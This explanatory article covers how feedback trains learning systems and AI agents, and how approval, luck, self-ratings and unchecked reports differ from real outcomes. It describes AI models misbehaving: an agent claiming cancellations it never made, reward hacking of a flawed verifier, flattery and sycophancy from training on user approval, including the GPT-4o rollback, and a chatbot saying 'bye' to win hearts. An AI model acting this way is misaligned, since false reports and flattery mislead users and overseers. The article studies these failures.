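# Telling real outcomes from approval, luck, self-rating and unchecked feedback in learning systems

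## How feedback changes a learning system

A learning system is a program whose behaviour changes in response to signals about how well it did. Examples include recommendation engines, game-playing programs and many products that companies build on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An agent is a language model that can also act on a user's behalf by looking things up, calling other programs and changing records. Developers want agents to improve with use, which produces plenty of material to learn from, including ratings, thanks, complaints, test results and the model's own comments on its work.

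The outcome of a task is what happened in the world, whatever anyone says about it. A feedback signal is anything the system receives and treats as information about how well it did. The signal counts as outcome evidence when it changes with the outcome and the system's own action caused that outcome. Much feedback fails at least one of these conditions, and a system that learns from it can learn to repeat its failures.

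### From attempt to changed behaviour

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that serves an airline's customers. A language model plays the customer and sees only the conversation. The agent talks with the customer and calls tools that read or change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A written rulebook sets out what the airline allows. In a later version of the test, the agent's instructions include tool names such as "cancel_reservation", "get_reservation_details" and "get_flight_status" (*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, 2026). *τ-bench* scores each attempt by comparing the final database with the state a correct agent would have left, and by checking that the agent's replies gave the customer any facts the task called for.

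A test of this kind only measures the agent, while learning also changes it through a repeated loop. The agent makes an attempt and receives a signal, something judges whether the attempt was good enough to learn from, and the system keeps a lesson that changes what the agent does next time. The lesson changes the system's policy, which is its current tendency to choose one action or answer over another.

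Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran an unusually simple version of this loop with small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A judge then chose which attempts the model would learn from. Depending on the run, the judge was the test's own score of the true result, the user's stated verdict, the model's reflection on its own work, or a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but never saw the result. Overnight, a training program fine-tuned the model on the accepted attempts and recent lessons from earlier nights, and the updated model was used the next day. Kongsilp did 127 such runs, the longest lasting a year.

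The training program has no access to the booking or the customer. It receives only the attempts that the judge accepted, and it trains the system to imitate all of them. Many commercial systems use a rule instead of a separate judge, such as "count a thumbs-up as a success", but the rule can make the same mistakes.

### Where a lesson lands

A lesson is what the system keeps from an attempt. It is often stored in the model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples of good responses, and training adjusts the weights to make similar responses more probable. The examples may come from people, from other models or, as in Kongsilp's runs, from the model's own accepted attempts. Training raises the probability of whatever text the examples contain, without testing whether it is true.

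In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company applies both stages to ChatGPT. The company bases its rewards on several signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The weight of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

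Two kinds of reinforcement learning differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people first see two responses to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and then scores many new responses that no person reads. The reward is therefore an estimate of what people would prefer.

The other variety, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, got its name from *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a training recipe for open language models. A fixed program checks each response and gives a set reward if the answer is correct and zero if it is not. The program compares answers to mathematics problems with an answer key and runs code against tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says the method is attractive because it removes the subjectivity of human preferences, the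 cost of collecting them and the need to train a reward model. An automatic check that accepts or rejects an attempt is called a verifier. Verifiers make errors too, at rates that vary widely with what they check.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand. In the common method that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out, the model writes a group of responses to one question, and the verifier gives response *i* a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0. Training then computes an advantage for each response,

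Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the verifier accepts two. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. Training pushes the policy towards the accepted answers and away from the rest. If one of the two accepted answers is in fact wrong, it has the same +1.7 as the right one. Gupta and Joshi observe that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, mistakes included.

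Feedback can also change a system's written memory while leaving its weights unchanged. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that keep records of past tasks and what they did in each. For each new task, the most similar records are retrieved and added to the model's prompt. One agent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, receives four past cases each time. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. An agent can therefore copy a failed attempt as readily as a successful one. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) adds that some agents also use feedback to revise the tools they write for themselves and the order of steps in their workflow.

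Finally, feedback can influence a company's decision to release an update. Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on sets of test questions, has experienced staff try it out, checks its safety and gives it to a small number of users. It then looks at those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two responses shown side by side, and their usage. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to its GPT-4o model because these users had reacted well, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days. The ratings in that trial did not change the model's weights, but people at the company relied on them when deciding which weights every ChatGPT user would get.

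Some products keep training their models after release. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, collects users' responses to its Composer model, turns them into rewards and updates the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if they show no serious regression. The cycle takes about five hours.

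### Thanks for a flight that nobody cancelled

Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a flight, and the fare rules allow it. The agent looks up the reservation and writes that the cancellation has gone through, but it never calls the cancellation tool, so the reservation is still active in the booking database. The customer thanks the agent and ticks "my problem is solved" on the closing form without opening the booking. When the system prompts the agent to grade its own work, the agent marks it as a success.

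Nearly the same thing happened in one of Kongsilp's runs, on the later version of the airline test. On the second day, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the agent did not complete the task. The customer, who could not see the database, thanked it and added, "That is all I needed." The model that rated users' reactions gave this one 100 out of 100, with a confidence of 0.99. The score accurately reflected the customer's mood, but the failed attempt became a lesson.

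Suppose that on another day the agent sends the same false confirmation, and an hour later the airline cancels the flight because of a storm, so this time the reservation is cancelled. The customer has what they asked for, and a program that checks the database would record a success, but the agent did nothing to cause it.

Between them, the two days contain four substitutes for outcome evidence:

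- Approval is the user's expressed liking of a response, here the customer's thanks, which would have read the same whether or not the booking was gone.
- Unverified feedback is a report that something worked or failed which neither its author nor anyone else has checked, here the tick on the form.
- A self-rating is a score that the learning model gives its own work, here the agent's mark for a cancellation it never made.
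- Luck is a good result that the system's action did not produce, here the storm.

Checking the database would show that the thanks, the tick and the self-rating were misleading, since the reservation is live in all three cases, but it would not reveal the storm's role. Determining that role requires working out what would have happened to the flight if the agent had done nothing, which neither the conversation record nor the booking record shows directly.

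### Why one wrong credit can multiply

In an ordinary customer-satisfaction report, a mistaken "solved" is one wrong entry among many. When an agent learns from that entry, the mistake also changes how it handles later conversations, which it then learns from in turn. An agent rewarded for announcing a cancellation it never made will announce more false cancellations. Customers who cannot see the database will keep thanking it, and each thank-you can reinforce the behavior.

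When a learner produces its own next training data, this is usually by design. Jackson and colleagues keep their cycle short so that the model being trained is as close as possible to the one that generated the data. Older data would make training harder and make it more likely that a behaviour is pushed past the point where it helps. This approach works well when credit is assigned correctly, but if it isn't, there is no outside set of correct examples to correct the policy.

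Kongsilp's results suggest that a few bad lessons can do lasting damage. In 20 runs on a simulated online shop, a separate model judged each attempt by reading the user's reaction. Each run took in at most six lessons on its first night, so a single failure could make up most of that night's training. Seven of the runs learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished two weeks later with scores between 0 and 3 out of 100, while an untrained model scores about 13. Of the other thirteen, only one finished below 28, and it never learned anything. The runs differed in the version of the judge and in how the simulated user behaved, so this is not a controlled comparison, but all of them started from about the same level. The training schedule may help explain why the damage lasted. Each night, the model trains again on its most recent lessons, and old ones drop out only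 as new ones arrive. A model that has stopped completing purchases gets few good lessons to replace the bad ones. One collapsed run that Kongsilp extended to 60 days stayed at zero throughout, still replaying its early failures.

Written memory can compound errors in the same way. The agent imitates a flawed record, the system stores the imitation, and later tasks retrieve both. Xiong and colleagues measured this effect by giving the same agents different rules for what to store. With a fixed memory of 100 records, the health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly. It scored 13.0% when it stored every attempt and 38.9% when it stored only attempts that matched the known correct answer. A driving agent's success rates followed the same pattern, at 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9%. A third agent, which classifies attacks on networks, scored almost the same when it stored everything (60.0%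 against 60.3%), so the size of the harm depends on the task. Memory can also go bad for reasons other than false credit. *Hippo* (2026) reports that an agent that keeps adding experience without consolidating it can do worse than one with no memory.

The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds of conversation and tested its behaviour every ten rounds. Its behaviour held steady until round 60, then deteriorated sharply. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. This explanation comes from the logs of one simulated agent, with ten test questions at each check, and nobody reran the sequence without the refund to see whether the agent's behaviour would still have deteriorated.

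## What makes a signal evidence of an outcome

The two conditions for outcome evidence concern measurement and attribution. Measurement means checking whether the outcome occurred, such as whether the reservation is gone from the airline's books. It failed in the case where the agent was thanked for a cancellation that never happened. Attribution means determining whether the agent's action caused the outcome, such as whether the reservation would still be live if the agent had acted differently. It failed in the case where the storm grounded the flight.

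Other fields make the same distinction. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) separates interpreting feedback from identifying which memory decisions contributed to an outcome. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* lists measurement bias and confounding as different kinds of bias.

Approval, self-rating and unverified feedback fail mainly on measurement, and coincidence fails on attribution. Approval can also fail on attribution. If a customer thanks the agent for cancelling a flight that a storm cancelled, the thanks match the record of the cancellation but reward the agent for something it didn't do.

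### What attribution compares

Attributing an outcome to an action always involves comparing that action with what else the agent could have done. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) gives the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, and one wins. The winner's numbers did lead to the prize, but any other numbers had the same chance, so the winner has no reason to choose them again.

A learning system can easily repeat actions that didn't contribute to a good outcome. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) imagine Alice, who plays football badly but wins because of her strong team-mate Megan. A basic reinforcement learning method would make everything Alice did in that game more likely, including her mistakes, because it credits each action with whatever reward follows.

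Even when the agent did cause the success, the credit can go to the wrong part of the attempt. *Hippo* describes a web agent that had to list a user's code repositories with more than 100 stars. The agent's success was scored correctly, but the program that wrote lessons could see the answer key, which read "N/A", and it stored the advice to return "N/A" if no repository passed the threshold. On three related tasks that did have repositories to name, the agent retrieved this lesson, answered "N/A", and failed all eight attempts at each. A later version hid the answer key from the lesson writer and left out lucky successes. It stored a procedure instead (sort the projects by stars, then check the counts), and the agent succeeded on all eight attempts at each of the same tasks. Because the developers made both changes at once, we can't tell from this comparison which one mattered.

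### Causal paths from action to signal

An action and a favourable signal can go together for three different reasons:

- The path runs through the outcome. The agent calls the cancellation tool, the booking becomes inactive, and a database check finds it inactive.
- The path runs through the rater's mood or beliefs. The agent writes a warm confirmation, the customer believes it, and the customer says thanks. The booking plays no part.
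- A confounder, meaning something that affects both the action and the result, links the two. A storm warning leads the agent to send a standard confirmation without calling the tool, and the same storm leads the airline to cancel the flight.

A signal is evidence of an outcome only insofar as the outcome affects it. A confounder, which influences both the action and the signal, is a worse problem than ordinary luck. A storm that strikes at random helps good and bad actions equally, so its effect averages out over many attempts. But if the storm warning also changes what the agent does, more data of the same kind will keep making the empty confirmation look effective. Separating the confirmation's effect from the storm's requires random assignment or a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

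Most real signals mix these paths. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a causal diagram of the labels people assign when they choose between two responses. One arrow runs to the label from the true reward, and another runs directly to it from a spurious factor such as length or flattery. In the training pairs for one test, the preferred response opened with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time, and the rejected response did the other 20%. A reward model that relied only on this phrase would pick the preferred response in 80% of pairs. More such pairs would not help, because the phrase would be just as strongly correlated with the label.

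The path through beliefs is further complicated because the agent helps shape those beliefs. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* describes errors in one variable that influence how another is measured. A false confirmation works this way because the customer relies on the agent's wrong account when reporting what happened.

### How much of the true signal survives

For a yes/no signal, two error rates describe how well it measures the outcome. Let f be the rate of accepted errors among failures, that is, the share of failed attempts that get a yes. Let m be the rate of missed successes, the share of successful attempts that get a no. If the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

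expected signal = f + (1 − f − m) × outcome.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for automatic verifiers. A verifier accepts a failure with probability f and a success with probability 1 − m. The difference, 1 − f − m, is usually written J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) traces J to the statistician Youden, who proposed it in 1950. J is 1 for a perfect signal and 0 for one that accepts failures as often as successes.

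Suppose the agent handles 100 cancellation requests and completes 40. Customers thank it after 80% of the completed requests and 50% of the failed ones, so f = 0.5 and m = 0.2. A database check accepts 2% of the failures and misses 10% of the successes.

| Signal | Yes after the 40 successes | Yes after the 60 failures | J | Share of yeses that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's thanks | 32 | 30 | 0.30 | 52% |
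| Database check | 36 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 97% |

So only 32 of the 62 thanks (52%) follow a success. That is slightly better than the 40% success rate of conversations picked at random, but a system that imitated every thanked attempt would still copy failures almost half the time.

J is the share of a true difference that shows up in the signal. If a developer compares this agent with a new version that completes 70 cancellations in 100, the real gap is 30 points. Thanks rise from 62% to 71%, a gap of 9 points (30 × 0.3). The database check would show a gap of about 26 points. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the developer would need about eleven times as many conversations to detect the improvement from thanks as from a perfect check.

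The same shrinkage happens during training. Gupta and Joshi point out that f raises the reward of every response equally, so subtracting the group's mean reward removes f and leaves the signal scaled by J. Rad and colleagues show that if the result is then divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards, the average advantage of a good response over a bad one becomes J divided by that standard deviation. In the cancellation example, this is about 2.0 for a perfect check, 1.8 for the database check and 0.6 for thanks. If J is zero, training favours neither successes nor failures, and if J is negative, it favours failures.

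J is sometimes negative. Before any training, Kongsilp used the model that reads users' reactions to judge 292 customer-service conversations. In the retail tasks, it found a yes after 50% of the completed tasks and 6% of the failed ones, so J was 0.44. In the airline tasks, it found a yes after 6% of the completed tasks and 30% of the failed ones, so J was −0.24. These values are rough because there were only 34 yeses in all. Part of the reversal may come from tasks in which the correct action is to refuse the customer's request, since a customer who has just been refused has little reason to sound satisfied.

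Anyone who knows f and m can also calculate the true rate from the observed signal. Cai and colleagues subtract f from the signal and divide by J. In the thanks example, this gives (0.62 − 0.5) / 0.3 = 0.4, the true completion rate. The result is the share of cancellations that went through, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also becomes unstable when J is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies chance fluctuations.

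J does not account for how common success is, which matters a good deal for a system that imitates whatever gets a yes. If the agent completed only 10 of 100 cancellations, with the same f and m, it would receive 53 thanks, only 8 of them after a success. The share of real successes among the database check's yeses would fall from 97% to about 83%. J would stay the same for both signals. A weak agent therefore needs a lower rate of accepted errors than a strong one to have the same share of real successes among the examples it learns from.

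### When errors depend on the action

The formula holds only if errors depend on nothing but the outcome. Every failure must have the same chance of a yes, however the agent behaved. The same condition applies when medical researchers sort patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who did not. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* explains that sorting errors unrelated to the treatment shrink its measured effect towards zero, much as J does.

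When error rates differ between the groups, the bias can go in either direction. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* reports simulations in which testing detected 97.5% of cases among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated. The typical odds ratio estimated for the vaccine's effect was 9% too high, but it was 4% too low when the two detection rates were swapped.

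Agents can easily create such differences. Suppose the agent above, which completes 40 cancellations in 100 and collects 62 thanks, always reports success. A more candid version completes 50 and admits its failures. Its customers thank it after 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, for 45 thanks in total. J is positive for both versions (0.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second), but choosing by thanks would favor the first, which completes fewer cancellations. The rate of accepted errors no longer cancels out, because it differs between the two agents.

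### Random and exploitable errors

A learner can arrive at this kind of difference without anyone designing it in. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier's error random if, given the true result, it is independent of the question and the response. A check that accepts 2% of failures at random keeps accepting 2% of them whatever the learner does. A systematic error depends on the question or the response, for example on a keyword or on how close a wrong answer is to the right one. The learner may learn to trigger or avoid such an error, which changes the error rates during training.

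An exploitable error is an accepted error that the policy can learn to produce. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must be able to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. So the same flaw in a verifier may be harmless with one model and exploitable with another. Some systematic errors offer nothing to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines weak software tests that some wrong programs pass. These programs contain no trick and read as honest attempts.

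J does not distinguish between these cases. For example, the database check might have a loophole that makes it accept any booking with the word "cancelled" in its notes field. At first the agent happens to write such a note in 2% of its failed attempts, so f is 0.02 and J is 0.88, as in the table. But writing the note is easier than completing a cancellation, and it earns the full reward. If the agent ends up writing one every time, the check accepts everything, f rises to 1, and J falls to 0. The original value of 0.88 was accurate, but it did not indicate that J could fall this way.

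The agent now controls f in the formula, so it can raise its expected signal by completing more cancellations or by raising f, and training rewards both equally. Raising the reward while the outcome stays the same or gets worse is known as reward hacking. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift as the policy changes, in which case J gives only the direction of learning at that moment. A low starting error rate doesn't guarantee less damage. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, a verifier that accepted near misses on one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, though it began with fewer errors.

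### Delayed, partial and disputed outcomes

The cancellation example is simple because the booking is either active or not, and anyone with access can look it up immediately. Many tasks have outcomes that are less clear-cut or harder to verify.

Suppose the customer also wants a refund that takes ten days to arrive. No signal collected at the end of the conversation can show whether the money came. The developer can either count only the cancellation as the outcome or wait to score the attempt until the refund is due. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) describes a memory system for agents that also waits, judging a stored item only when the episode ends. A success then counts in the item's favour. A failure counts against it only if the system also detected the agent going round in a loop, and any other failure is treated as inconclusive. Because the rule requires more evidence to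 count a failure than a success, a lucky success can still count in favour of a useless item.

Waiting improves measurement but makes attribution harder, since more events come between the action and the result. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tests this on a small task in which the first of an agent's 100 choices sends it down one of two branches. On one branch, the agent receives a reward of 1 if its final choice is correct. On the other, a coin flip almost immediately determines a reward that averages about half as much. Agents trained with methods that could not assign credit across the long delay learned to choose the coin-flip branch.

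When a goal can be partly achieved, f and m have no value until someone decides what counts as a success. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, each purchase scores between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the request in type, attributes, options and price. The judge with access to the true score accepted anything from 0.5 upwards, while the simpler of the simulated customers said "perfect" only at 1, so a purchase scoring 0.7 would satisfy the judge but not the customer. A cut-off also discards every difference above it. Agents trained with that judge went from buying something in 19% of test tasks to 99%, but the average score of a purchase fell from 67 to 63 out of 100. Kongsilp did not try other cut-offs, so it is unknown how much the cut-off contributed to the drop, but accepting purchases at 0.5 gives an agent no reason to look for a closer match. When a goal has separate parts, such as three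 flights to cancel, scoring each part keeps more information.

Sometimes people disagree about what the outcome is. Suppose an airline customer demands a refund that the fare rules forbid, and the agent correctly refuses. The task succeeded under the airline's rules but failed in the customer's view. The customer's complaint is good evidence of what they wanted but misleading evidence of whether the agent followed the rules. In other tasks, such as writing a birthday verse, the outcome may simply be whether the user likes the result.

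Gupta and Joshi observe that the reward a designer intends "is already a choice". A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a success if only the answer matters, but an accepted error if the reasoning matters too. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues define "true" as what the user believes to be true. Better measurement cannot settle such questions. Gupta and Joshi also survey a study that trained models on medical questions, with a judge scoring the answers against a written list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend under a strong judge. Even so, other judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the original model's on 78.4% of the questions.

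## User approval and preference

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' ratings cost a company nothing, suit its interest in satisfied customers and let a model adapt to individual tastes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta argue that users' opinions should count because paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and the people who use the product may want something else.

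The case for training on approval rests on two premises:

1. People tend to approve of responses that help them.
2. A system trained to earn more approval will therefore help people more.

The first premise is about responses that people have already rated. The second is a prediction about responses that training has not yet produced, and it can be false even when the first is true.

### Whether people approve of what helps them

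Some evidence supports the first premise. Han and colleagues studied the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. They found that Love reactions and helpfulness generally went together, and that users who gave hearts were more likely to still be active in their second week. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Few users give ratings. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, put the share willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, and note that these users often hold extreme opinions. GPT-4 labelled about 89,000 real conversations based on what users wrote next, and marked 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Wang, Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer its own fresh attempt over a reply that had annoyed a user, and its score on a test of real user requests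 rose from 48.7 to 51.1 after two rounds. When they instead trained the model to prefer replies that had satisfied users over its own attempts, its score fell to 37.9. This fits the idea that complaints are more informative than praise, but the second method also used a fixed set of old replies and taught the model to reject its own answers, including any good ones.

The most studied problem with approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user when it should correct or disagree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, documented it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or a poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user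 suggested a wrong answer but stressed that they were unsure, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of preference data collected by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the model

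P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where φᵢ is +1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if response B does and 0 if neither does, αᵢ is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the sum into a probability. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful responses.

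In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues took 266 common misconceptions and compared a reply that agreed with the user's mistake with replies that corrected it. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so a wish to be agreed with cannot explain their errors. They had no internet access and struggled to tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts.

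### How measurement has changed since 2023

Early tests mostly counted how often a model moved towards the user's view, which penalises a model for agreeing with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that needed correction or qualification. Its grader, a language model, first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

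They applied the scale to three sets of human preferences, including HH-RLHF, the set Sharma and colleagues had used. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable reply minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Preference data | Gap, all pairs | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
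| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters prefer agreement mostly when the user is right. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on replies to their own questions, the preference for agreement is strongest where agreement does harm. Annotators for Community Alignment, which researchers designed to study differing values across five countries, slightly preferred the reply that pushed back. Whether raters prefer agreement therefore depends on who they are, what they are rating and what they have been asked to judge.

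Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. They also acknowledge that good data could still teach flattery, because a model rewarded for agreeing with many correct claims may learn that agreement earns reward. Their counts of preferences don't establish how the data affect a trained model.

Their other experiments found more sources of sycophancy. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automatic judge favour agreement. A small model trained with scoring rules that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with rules that suppressed them. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

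Reducing a model's agreement with users can also go too far. *BASIL* and other recent work treat sycophancy as a failure to weigh evidence properly, and on that view a user's objection should sometimes change the model's answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model may become less reliable if developers suppress the user's influence without preserving the model's ability to update on evidence. For example, an airline agent that never accepts corrections would ignore a customer who correctly says it has opened the wrong booking.

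### What training does to the link between approval and help

Suppose that the approval a response earns is the sum of two parts, A = H + S. H is how much the response helps. S is its appeal, meaning everything that pleases without helping, such as compliments or a cheerful ending. Suppose also that H and S vary independently among the responses a model writes now, each following a bell curve. If a developer picks responses for their approval, the average gain in help is

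gain in H = gain in A × Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(S)).

If help and appeal have equal variances, a 2-point gain in approval brings 1 point of help and 1 point of appeal. If the standard deviation of appeal is three times that of help, the same gain brings only 0.2 points of help. Help still rises, so it is fair to say that mild selection for approval does some good whenever the first premise holds.

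The objection is that training on approval goes beyond mild selection and moves the policy towards responses unlike those used to measure the link between approval and help. Once an agent has cancelled a booking, for example, it can keep raising approval by adding compliments, without helping the user any more. Approval can also rise while help falls, as when the agent replaces a correction with praise.

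### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with a product that 500 million people used each week. Its update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

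In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which likely amplified the shift. Memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly. The company reported no results for the same update without the thumbs reward, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change that reward caused.

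A change in reward weights alone could make training favor flattery. In an invented example, a flattering reply lowers the primary reward by 1 point and raises the thumbs reward by 2. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and thumbs have 0.1, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. At weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2 points, even though the users and their ratings are the same.

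Before the release, OpenAI got good results on its test sets and in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or new version. Some expert testers had doubts, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It later said it had been wrong to launch because of the favourable results.

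The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test probably measured what it was built to measure. Random assignment can show that people like one version more than another, but not that it helps them more. User feedback also helped expose the problem once the model was in wide use, so companies still have reason to pay attention to it.

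OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes add a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually discover that a reply misled them, but it helps less when they never find out.

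### Hearts for saying goodbye

In a more direct test at Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a Love reaction, using a million examples from the company's chatbot. Users give this reaction to only about 0.1% of replies, so the researchers raised the share of replies that had received it to 10% of the training examples. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, all with a helpfulness reward weighted at 0.7 and a safety reward weighted at 0.3. The reward for predicted Love reactions had a weight of zero in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

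In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% in the second version and 16% in the third. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop. Part of the drop may have come from splitting training between more goals, since the version with no love reward was trained only on helpfulness and safety.

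The share of the chatbot's replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.72% in the first version to 2.0% in the second and 2.8% in the third. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The end of a pleasant conversation led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two went together, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. In another, it said "bye" turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on the love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

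The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But it was bad at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down correct refusals because users rarely send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues thought it was likely to be useful only for improving tone or style.

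### Four biases in a thumbs-up

A second Meta team met the same difficulties in a product built for companionship and entertainment. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's main reward came from annotators' choices between replies. They also trained models to predict what users would do next, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation, but decided these predictions were unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning. They give four reasons.

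One problem with user ratings is delayed feedback. An assistant may need to ask a question before it can answer well, but users tend to rate only the answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up ratings therefore favours long answers over clarifying questions, even when the question made the answer possible. For example, an airline agent would get no reward for asking which of two bookings to cancel.

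Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues call this ending bias. It rewards flattering farewells, just as hearts rewarded "bye".

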